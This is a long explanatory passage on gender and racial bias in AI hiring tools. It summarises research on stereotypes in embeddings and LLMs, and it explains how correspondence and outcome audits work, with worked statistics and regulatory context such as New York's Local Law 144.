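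Old decisions can also have lasting effects without any retraining. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a system that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months in which Jobindex did not retrain it. A woman's chance of being among the system's top recommendations was about 70% of a man's. When recruiters searched without the system, a woman's chance of being contacted was 81% of a man's.

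Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its preference from earlier years, when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. Jobindex trained it on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so it could learn only from people the recruiters had chosen. This explanation remains untested. Part of the gap may also reflect which jobs employers were advertising, because the 70% figure compares women and men across all available CVs, whether or not they suited a particular vacancy.

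## How do language models pick up and repeat stereotypes about workers?

An LLM can stereotype workers without seeing any employer's hiring records, because it learns from websites, books and other text that often describes workers in stereotyped ways. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a document and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. If sentences about nurses usually continue with "she" and sentences about engineers with "he", learning this pattern helps the model make fewer mistakes.

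The pattern affects applicants only if it changes what the model writes about them or how it scores them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a research survey, groups tests for such patterns into tests of word association, text generation and decision-making.

### Word associations

Before LLMs, researchers looked for stereotypes in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software calculates for each word from the contexts in which it appears. Newer matching tools use the same kind of lists to compare CVs with job descriptions. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a test for stereotypes in embeddings that became widely used. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and psychologists treat a faster response as a sign of a stronger mental association. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains that the version for embeddings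 uses the similarity between words instead of response times.

One use of the test is to measure whether male names are closer than female names to words about careers. Each name gets a score:

s = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The test then compares the two groups of names:

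d = (average s of male names − average s of female names) / standard deviation of s across all the names

Suppose the average score is 0.08 for male names and −0.06 for female names, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Then d is 0.14 / 0.10, or 1.4. A d of zero means no difference between the groups, and the maximum is about 2.

*Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) reports that Caliskan and her co-authors found career words such as "executive" closer to male names in word embeddings, and family words such as "home" closer to female names. More generally, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that embeddings trained on large public collections of text reproduced the biases that psychologists had measured in people.

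An association inside an embedding can lead to both representational and allocative harm, but only once a system uses it to depict people or to help decide who gets a job. For example, a matching tool could rate a woman as a slightly weaker match for a management job because of her first name.

### What post-training changes

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from stating stereotypes openly. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In an experiment that did not concern workers, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentences to complete, such as ones beginning "We are" (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*). Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with it did.

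Researchers use two terms from psychology for the biases that may remain in a model after post-training. A model shows explicit bias when it expresses a stereotype in answer to a direct question about a group. It shows implicit bias when a stereotype affects how it does an indirect task, such as pairing names with words. Calling a bias implicit doesn't mean that the model has an unconscious mind.

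Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did well on standard tests of explicit bias. When a question contained too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time and did not fall back on a stereotype. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models with post-training an indirect test. The prompt contained two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices. It told the model to write one of the names after each word. The score for this example is:

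bias = share of Julia's words that concern weddings + share of Ben's words that concern offices − 1

Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. A model gives Julia six wedding words and two office words, and gives Ben one wedding word and five office words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A score of 0 would mean no stereotyped pattern, and 1 would mean that Julia got every wedding word and Ben every office word.

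The eight models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, which covered race, gender, religion and health. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Larger models tended to show stronger associations.

Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. They had GPT-4 invent profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. In another test, GPT-4 matched two candidates with an executive job and a secretarial job. It was more likely to recommend the candidate with a typically white name for the executive job and the one with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic name for the secretarial job.

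These tests force a comparison, since one candidate has to get the worse job. GPT-4's answers were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time and accepted a yes or no, though some bias remained. An employer who asks an LLM to rank candidates may therefore get more stereotyped results than one who has it assess each CV separately. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to this, because human raters usually compare answers, but they did not test it.

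GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions to some extent. Each one-point increase in its bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, GPT-4 completed the word test and made the decision in the same prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decision tasks closely mirrored the word test, which may make them less like real decisions.

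The word pairings are evidence that the models reproduce stereotypes, which is a representational harm if a user sees them. The job assignments show only how allocative harm could occur, because the candidates were imaginary and had no CVs beyond the short profiles the model wrote. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### What ChatGPT writes about women and men

Some of the first evidence of how LLMs describe workers came from reference letters. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) began with 120 letters that ChatGPT wrote from little more than a name, sex, age and occupation. The odds of words about agency appearing, such as leadership words, were 18% higher in men's letters than in women's, while the odds for words about communion (warmth and care) were 9% lower.

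A model given so little information has to make up the rest, so the researchers also supplied biographies adapted from Wikipedia. They changed the name and sex in each but kept the career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, an early open model, wrote 4,228. Both models used a larger share of agentic sentences for men. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, while the difference in formality was weak. In one pair of letters based on the same career, ChatGPT called the woman "great to work with" and the man "a standout in the industry".

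The difference was greater in the sentences the models made up. Wan and colleagues used another program to find sentences that the biography didn't support, and for women these were even less agentic than the letters as a whole. A referee who checks a draft only for factual mistakes could easily leave these sentences in, since a phrase about someone's easygoing nature is hard to call false.

The letters show representational harm. Research on letters written by people suggests that they could also lead to allocative harm, because readers generally consider candidates more employable when they are described as agentic. Wan and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between candidates based on the letters, and they measured agency with a classifier trained on examples that ChatGPT had written.

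The problem may have become smaller since then. In 2026, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* examined letters for applicants to train as orthopaedic surgeons. It found no significant difference between letters for men and women in length or broad measures of language. Small differences remained in some types of word, including those about communication and helping others, and it is unclear whether they would matter to a reader. Surgical training is a narrow setting, so this result doesn't show that newer models write about men and women equally in every occupation.

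CVs allow a more concrete test because they contain dates. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 CVs in June 2024, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The researchers had matched the 16 female and 16 male names for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them.

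| Detail in the CV | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent |
| Relevant experience | 0.9 years less |

The applicants in CVs without a name fell between the two groups in age, so ChatGPT made women younger and men older than its default applicant.

This unflattering stereotype is also inaccurate, since US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. It probably comes from the training text. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model trained on web text, Guilbeault and colleagues found that the more strongly an occupation or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it tended to be associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. They found the same tendency in eight other language models, but this doesn't prove that the training text caused ChatGPT's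 choices.

The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age helped men by 0.04 points more than women, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

The invented CVs are clear evidence of representational harm. They would keep a real woman from getting a job only if she or an employer relied on details that ChatGPT had made up, and most applicants would supply their own dates. The scores could more plausibly lead to allocative harm, but ChatGPT had written different CVs for women and men, so the scores don't isolate the effect of sex as well as a test with matched CVs would.

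### Dialect and the jobs that models assign

Post-training may also miss a stereotype if the prompt never names the group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

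Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt about the person who said it and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective or occupation. Any consistent difference within the pairs had to come from the dialect.

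The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious work. They associated the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs that usually require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. They also linked it with music and entertainment. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige. The pattern appeared in every model, though it was weaker in GPT-3.5.

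Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models reacted badly to any non-standard English. Their tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors showed that this did not explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as the use of "be" for habitual actions, were enough to produce the stereotypes.

When the researchers instead asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives among their strongest associations. To see what human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it, and rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

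| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small change in the second is not. The two models may differ in other ways, so human feedback may not account for the whole change.

The researchers' explanation is that developers recognise openly racist text, so they filter it out and train against it. Common human feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The explanation is plausible and also fits the results of Bai and colleagues, whose indirect tasks would have been just as unlikely to appear in post-training.

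The adjectives show representational harm. Hofmann and colleagues describe the job assignments as allocative harm, but no speaker lost an opportunity, so the assignments are better evidence of how such harm could occur. Each prompt contained one tweet and no qualifications. Few people write a CV in dialect, so the risk is greater where software assesses social media posts or informal written answers. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may not hold for the models that employers use in late 2026.

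### How the wording of an advert changes the scores

The employer's text can also bring out a stereotype. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), by two researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers told each model to act as a recruitment agent and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a vacancy to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's sex or race but no CV.

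The experiment on sex used 20 adverts written in agentic language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in communal language, with words such as "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 for the agentic adverts and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men's average rose much less, from 6.85 to 7.11, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The models responded more to the advert's wording when the candidate was a woman. Women scored only 0.13 points below men on the agentic adverts and 0.42 points above them on the communal ones. This looks more like steering women towards caring work than marking them down for every job.

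The agentic and communal adverts also described different work. The agentic set included a regional director and a construction manager, and the communal set a receptionist and a classroom aide. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi removed the job titles, they still found a gap of 0.69 points for women, while the titles alone produced no significant gap. But many of the descriptions still mentioned patients, children or sales targets, so the models may have reacted to the type of work as well as to the adjectives.

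The experiment on race avoided this problem by using 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair promised equal opportunities, and the other emphasised tradition, polish and cultural fit.

| Candidate's race in the prompt | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
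| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

The "cultural fit" wording lowered every group's score, and non-white candidates' scores fell furthest. Much of this larger fall came from their high starting scores with the inclusive adverts, some of which had explicitly welcomed them. White candidates had the lowest average across models with both types of advert, but Mistral rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones with the "cultural fit" adverts.

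In a further experiment, the models played job seekers and rated their interest in each vacancy. The "cultural fit" wording reduced interest by 0.73 points when the prompt gave no race. The reduction was about the same for white job seekers (0.68) but larger for Asian American (1.08), Hispanic American (1.25) and Black job seekers (1.60). Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the explicit racial label was the main cause of the differences between groups. For Black job seekers, the label accounted for 0.87 of the 1.60 points, and the wording alone for the rest. The researchers did not repeat this check for the recruiter's scores or for sex.

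This dependence on labels limits what the study implies for ordinary screening, since CVs don't usually state an applicant's race. The models also saw no qualifications, so they had little besides the labels to base a score on, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect smaller effects with full CVs. All six models were much smaller than those behind leading chatbots, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

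The study shows how allocative harm could occur. If a job board used such scores to recommend vacancies, it could show a woman fewer openings for sales directors. She would not apply for the jobs she never saw, so she would have no rejection to complain about.

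## How is a hiring system audited for bias?

Auditors use two main methods to test a hiring system for bias. In a correspondence audit, they submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. In an outcome audit, they compare how often the system advances real applicants from each group.

### Correspondence audits of human employers

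Researchers developed the correspondence audit, which uses written applications, to study human employers. It avoids two problems with some earlier US studies, which sent pairs of actors to job interviews. The actors in a pair were never identical, and they knew what the study was about and could influence its result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They adapted CVs from job sites, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group, and usually sent each employer two from each group. They randomly gave one stronger and one weaker CV a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh.

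The researchers found possible names in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise these as Black names, even though both are much more common among Black men.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. At those rates, a white applicant would need to send about 10 applications to get one callback, and a Black applicant about 15. A stronger CV raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white applicants and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Black applicants.

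Most employers treated the white and Black applicants the same, usually because they called none of them. About 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black ones. A single employer's response to four CVs is very weak evidence about that employer, so an audit needs many applications.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, solved this problem by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to eight per vacancy. The applications went out in pairs, one with a white name and one with a Black name. Within 30 days, the companies had responded to 25.1% of the applications with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other details they had varied at random.

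The gap varied considerably between companies, and Kline and his co-authors identified 23 that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. The average gap between men and women was almost zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, which an audit reporting only the average would miss.

These two studies provide the human baseline for audits of LLMs. Both measured only whether employers contacted an applicant, so neither shows how many job offers Black applicants lost.

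### Running the test on a language model

An LLM can replace the employer in the same experiment. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way, and their procedure is simple enough to copy:

1. Build the CVs. Gao and his co-authors started with 6,007 real adverts for entry-level US jobs. For each advert they created four fictitious candidates, with schools and former employers that suited the place and the industry.
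2. Vary the name. They made two copies of each candidate's profile and gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name of the same sex. Education, work history and age stayed the same.
3. Fix the prompt. Every model received the same instructions, which told it to act as a hiring manager, read one advert and one profile, and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, to zero.
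4. Record the decision. They saved each answer and excluded any that contained neither "yes" nor "no". An auditor should also check whether such failures are more common for one group, since excluding them could then distort the result.
5. Compare the pairs. The auditor counts how often only the white applicant got a "yes" and how often only the Black applicant did.

Auditors who start from real CVs need to change more than the name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced pronouns and other clues to race and sex throughout each application. They then asked the models to identify the race and sex of the altered applicants. This check matters because a model that misses the clues will pass the audit even if it is biased. In most cases, the models' answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

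*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that this check shows only that the model detected the signal. Population records are needed to show that a name belongs mostly to one group.

Using many names also keeps one unusual name from determining the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Within each racial group, it gives the male and female versions of an applicant the same surname, so the surname can't cause a difference between them.

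The wording of the prompt and other design choices can change the result, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that these effects are about as large as demographic bias. A careful auditor therefore repeats the test with several prompts.

### Calculating the gap and testing it

The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023. It produced these results for 24,024 pairs:

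| Decisions on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both applicants | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only for the white-named applicant | 953 |
| "Yes" only for the Black-named applicant | 443 |

The callback gap is the difference between the last two counts, divided by the number of pairs:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with the same answer add equally to both groups' callback rates, so they cancel out in the subtraction.

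McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain such an imbalance. It uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If the model had no general preference for either group, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. With *b* for the pairs that favoured the white applicant and *c* for those that favoured the Black applicant, the test statistic is:

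χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A value of 186 practically rules out chance.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advert, and an advert that brings out a bias in one pair may do so in the other three. The researchers therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times. Each time, they drew 6,006 adverts at random from the 6,006 usable ones, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the gap remains after accounting for the shared adverts.

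Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, citing Kline and colleagues. But the main estimate in the Kline study is 2.1 points, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. None of the newer models significantly favoured white applicants.

Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If 14 unbiased models each have a 5% chance of failing, and the tests are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one will fail. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.36% here. Two models had gaps that were significant at 5% but not at this stricter threshold.

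A model can respond to applicants' names and still show a gap near zero. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (11.7%). It favoured the white applicant in 1,382 of these and the Black applicant in 1,421, so the gap was only 0.16 percentage points and not significant under McNemar's test. The model may have reacted to particular names in ways that cancelled out, or its answers may have varied at random, which can happen even at a temperature of zero. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by submitting each application twice under the same name and counting how often the answer changes.

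Before starting, an auditor also needs to know how many pairs to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the approximate number is:

pairs needed = 7.85 × share of pairs with different answers / gap²

With figures like those for GPT-3.5-turbo (0.058 and 0.0212), about 1,000 pairs would be enough. A gap of half a point would require about 18,000. Both estimates assume independent pairs, so an auditor who reuses adverts may need more.

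### What else a name signals

A name can suggest an applicant's class, education and family origin as well as race and sex. If "Lakisha" gets fewer callbacks than "Emily", part of the reason may be that the employer assumes Lakisha is poor.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this explanation by looking up how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. For Aisha, 77% had, compared with 31% for Latonya, yet CVs with the name Aisha received callbacks 2.2% of the time and those with the name Latonya 9.1%. If employers had been reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but they did not among men or women of either race. Chance could explain much of the variation between names, because each female name appeared on only about 200 CVs and each male name on about 70. Kline and colleagues, with far more applications, also found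 no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex.

These comparisons can't rule out a stereotype that affects all Black names alike. If employers assume that anyone with a distinctively Black name comes from a poor family, they will treat Aisha the same way however educated her mother actually is.

There is good evidence that people make such assumptions. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 people in the US. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey that also stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names, though the difference was much smaller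 when the degree came from an elite private university.

Names can also suggest that a person is foreign. Survey respondents in the US have judged people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. An unfamiliar name may put a reader off simply because it is harder to process.

LLMs make similar associations. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what they inferred from the names in its audit. The models identified the intended race every time and never rated a white name as lower in status. Two of them also rated the Black names as the least familiar. To separate race from status, an auditor would need Black and white names that readers associate with the same status.

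An audit that varies applicants' names is sound evidence of unequal treatment but weaker evidence about race alone, because a name can also suggest class. An applicant called Lakisha may lose the interview because the employer objects to her race or because the employer assumes from her name that she is poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan also caution that their result may not apply to the average Black applicant, whose name may be less distinctive.

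### Outcome audits and the four-fifths rule

An outcome audit starts with a list of real applicants and records each one's sex, race and result at a particular stage of hiring. The auditor then calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants selected / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of disparate impact. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%). The women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, so the tool fails the rule.

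With so few applicants, chance could account for the difference. The usual test divides the gap between the selection rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of men and women, and *p* is the overall selection rate, 81 / 300 or 0.27. The standard error is 0.05437, so z is 0.09 / 0.05437, or about 1.66. To be significant at the 5% level, z would have to exceed 1.96.

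A much larger employer can have the opposite result:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 | Fails | 1.66 |
| Large employer | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.90 | Passes | 5.40 |

The large employer passes the rule, although a gap of this size would arise by chance less than one time in a million. If it had selected women at the same rate as men, 300 more women would have advanced, compared with nine more at the small employer. An audit should report both the impact ratio, which measures the size of a difference, and the z-test, which measures how unlikely that difference would be by chance.

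The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. The same calculation applied to the correspondence audits gives:

| Audit | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Callback gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 92% | about 90% | 2.1 | 0.98 |

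GPT-3.5-turbo would pass the four-fifths rule, despite overwhelming evidence that it treated identical applications differently. It accepted 91% of all applications, so a two-point gap between white and Black applicants leaves the ratio of their acceptance rates close to 1. The difference looks larger in the rejection rates, which were about 8% for white applicants and 10% for Black applicants.

The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can use the ratio as a measure whatever happens to the rule.

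### Small groups and combinations of groups

An audit can miss a bias if it examines sex and race only separately. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 40 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women. It selects 30% of men and 30% of women, and also 30% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Yet it selects white women and Black men at half the rate of white men and Black women.

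Real employers also treat combinations of race and gender differently. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men.

New York City's audit law, Local Law 144, requires impact ratios for sex, for race, and for combinations of the two, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. But dividing applicants more finely leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the ratios less reliable. The city lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this excludes some of the people the law should protect, such as Native American applicants, and recommends abolishing the exemption. An alternative is to publish the figures for small groups with margins of error.

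### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. Without a cut-off there is no selection rate, so New York's rules use the median, the middle score among all applicants. The auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median and divides it by the highest share in any group. If 60% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

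Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise this measure because it looks at only one point in the range of scores. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. This can happen when both groups have the same average score but men's scores are more spread out, so more men are at the top and bottom.

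Filippi and colleagues, of the company Holistic AI, found a less extreme version of the problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. For this group, the model would have passed the four-fifths rule on the city's measure but failed it on the company's decisions. It would have failed on both for Black candidates.

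The researchers checked each of the ten models for bias by sex and by ethnicity. In four of these 20 checks, the median and the real cut-off led to different conclusions about at least one group. The median missed a problem in three and gave a false alarm in the fourth. The two measures agreed in the other 16 checks, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top few per cent should expect more disagreement.

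Filippi and colleagues recommend calculating the impact ratio at the employer's own cut-off if the employer knows it. Otherwise, they suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which the tool passes. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was a reassuring 0.83, but the tool passed at only 65% of the cut-offs. Their simplest advice is to report several measures, which seems right because no single number describes a whole range of scores.

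### What each method can show

Gaebler and colleagues used both methods on the same 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 to 5 based on the applicant's CV and a transcript of recorded interview answers. To the researchers' knowledge, the district did not use such a tool.

The outcome audit's results depended on the cut-off. If only applicants with a 5 advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. If those with a 4 also advanced, white applicants had higher rates. With a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. Several of these differences were too uncertain to rely on, and none showed whether the model was biased or some groups were better qualified.

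To find out, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Qualifications were the same for every group, but the average ratings still differed moderately. The signals of race and sex had therefore affected the model's ratings, a conclusion the outcome audit could not establish.

| | Correspondence audit | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|
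| What it tests | Whether a name or other signal changes the decision on the same application | Whether groups advance at different rates |
| Closest legal concept | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
| What it needs | A way to submit test applications | Real decisions, with applicants' sex and race |
| What it can miss | Bias through proxies that the auditor did not vary | Unequal treatment hidden by differences between the applicants |

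A tool that deletes names before scoring will pass any test that changes only names. Gaebler and colleagues warn that passing such a test offers limited reassurance, because proxies remain. Swapping names would not have exposed the penalty that Amazon's tool gave to the word "women's". An auditor would have had to compare "women's chess club captain" with "chess club captain". An outcome audit can detect the combined effect of all such proxies without identifying them in advance, but it can't show which detail caused the gap or whether it was relevant to the job. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a group's impact ratio also can't explain why the tool rejected a particular person.

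Outsiders can run a correspondence audit of any publicly available LLM. They can also apply for jobs through a company's website, as Kline and colleagues did, but that tests the company's software and recruiters together. In their experiment, the racial gap varied little between the vendors that ran the companies' hiring websites. The researchers took this as a sign that screening software was unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

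An outcome audit usually requires the employer or vendor to cooperate, because they hold the records. Even they may not know the sex or race of applicants who chose not to state it. The auditor also has to decide whether to examine the software's recommendations or the employer's final choices, a question that New York's rules leave open. If recruiters override the software, the two could have quite different impact ratios.

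Neither method tests whether a tool is less accurate for one group than another, because neither uses data on how well applicants could do the job.

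## Which groups do language models favour when they screen applicants?

When auditors change only the name on a CV, most LLMs tested since 2024 either treat men and women alike or slightly favour women. But women have fared worse in some tests, particularly when the models recommended pay or when CVs suggested the applicant's sex through hobbies instead of a name.

Results for racial and ethnic minorities vary more. Some audits found a preference for white names, and others found a small preference for Black names. Several found a penalty for Black men. In a test that simulated hiring in Singapore, models ranked Malay and Indian applicants lowest. All of these audits simulate hiring, so they can't show how many people have missed out on jobs.

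### The first audits, in 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the kind of language models that newer matching tools use to compare CVs with job descriptions. HR Dive reports that across 550 real CVs, the models favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a callback gap of two or three percentage points.

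Journalists at Bloomberg had GPT-3.5 rank CVs and reported racial bias. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) also audited GPT-3.5 and found race and gender biases when the model assessed CVs and when it wrote them, according to a summary in *Small Changes, Big Impact*.

The audit of teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues, however, found that, with qualifications held constant, language models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The audit covered eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two models from the French company Mistral. The Mistral models showed smaller racial differences.

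The school district in that audit is unusually diverse, which might have influenced the model, so Gaebler and colleagues replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minority applicants. Rewording the prompt or leaving out the interview transcripts didn't change the pattern either.

*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found bias against men. Seven of the ten models it tested put men at a significant disadvantage in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare.

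Being more likely to get a job does not guarantee equal pay. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models 120 real CVs from 24 fields. They varied the applicant's name or pronouns and asked separately how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them.

Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired. But with the basic prompt and ordinary male and female names, the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six models tested that way. Most of the models, though not GPT-4 or Gemini, still recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where a Mistral model recommended 89 cents for women for every dollar it recommended for men. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under 3 cents.

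The model received each question separately, so hiring more women can't have caused the lower pay. An audit that recorded only whether applicants advanced would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the bias against them in pay.

### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

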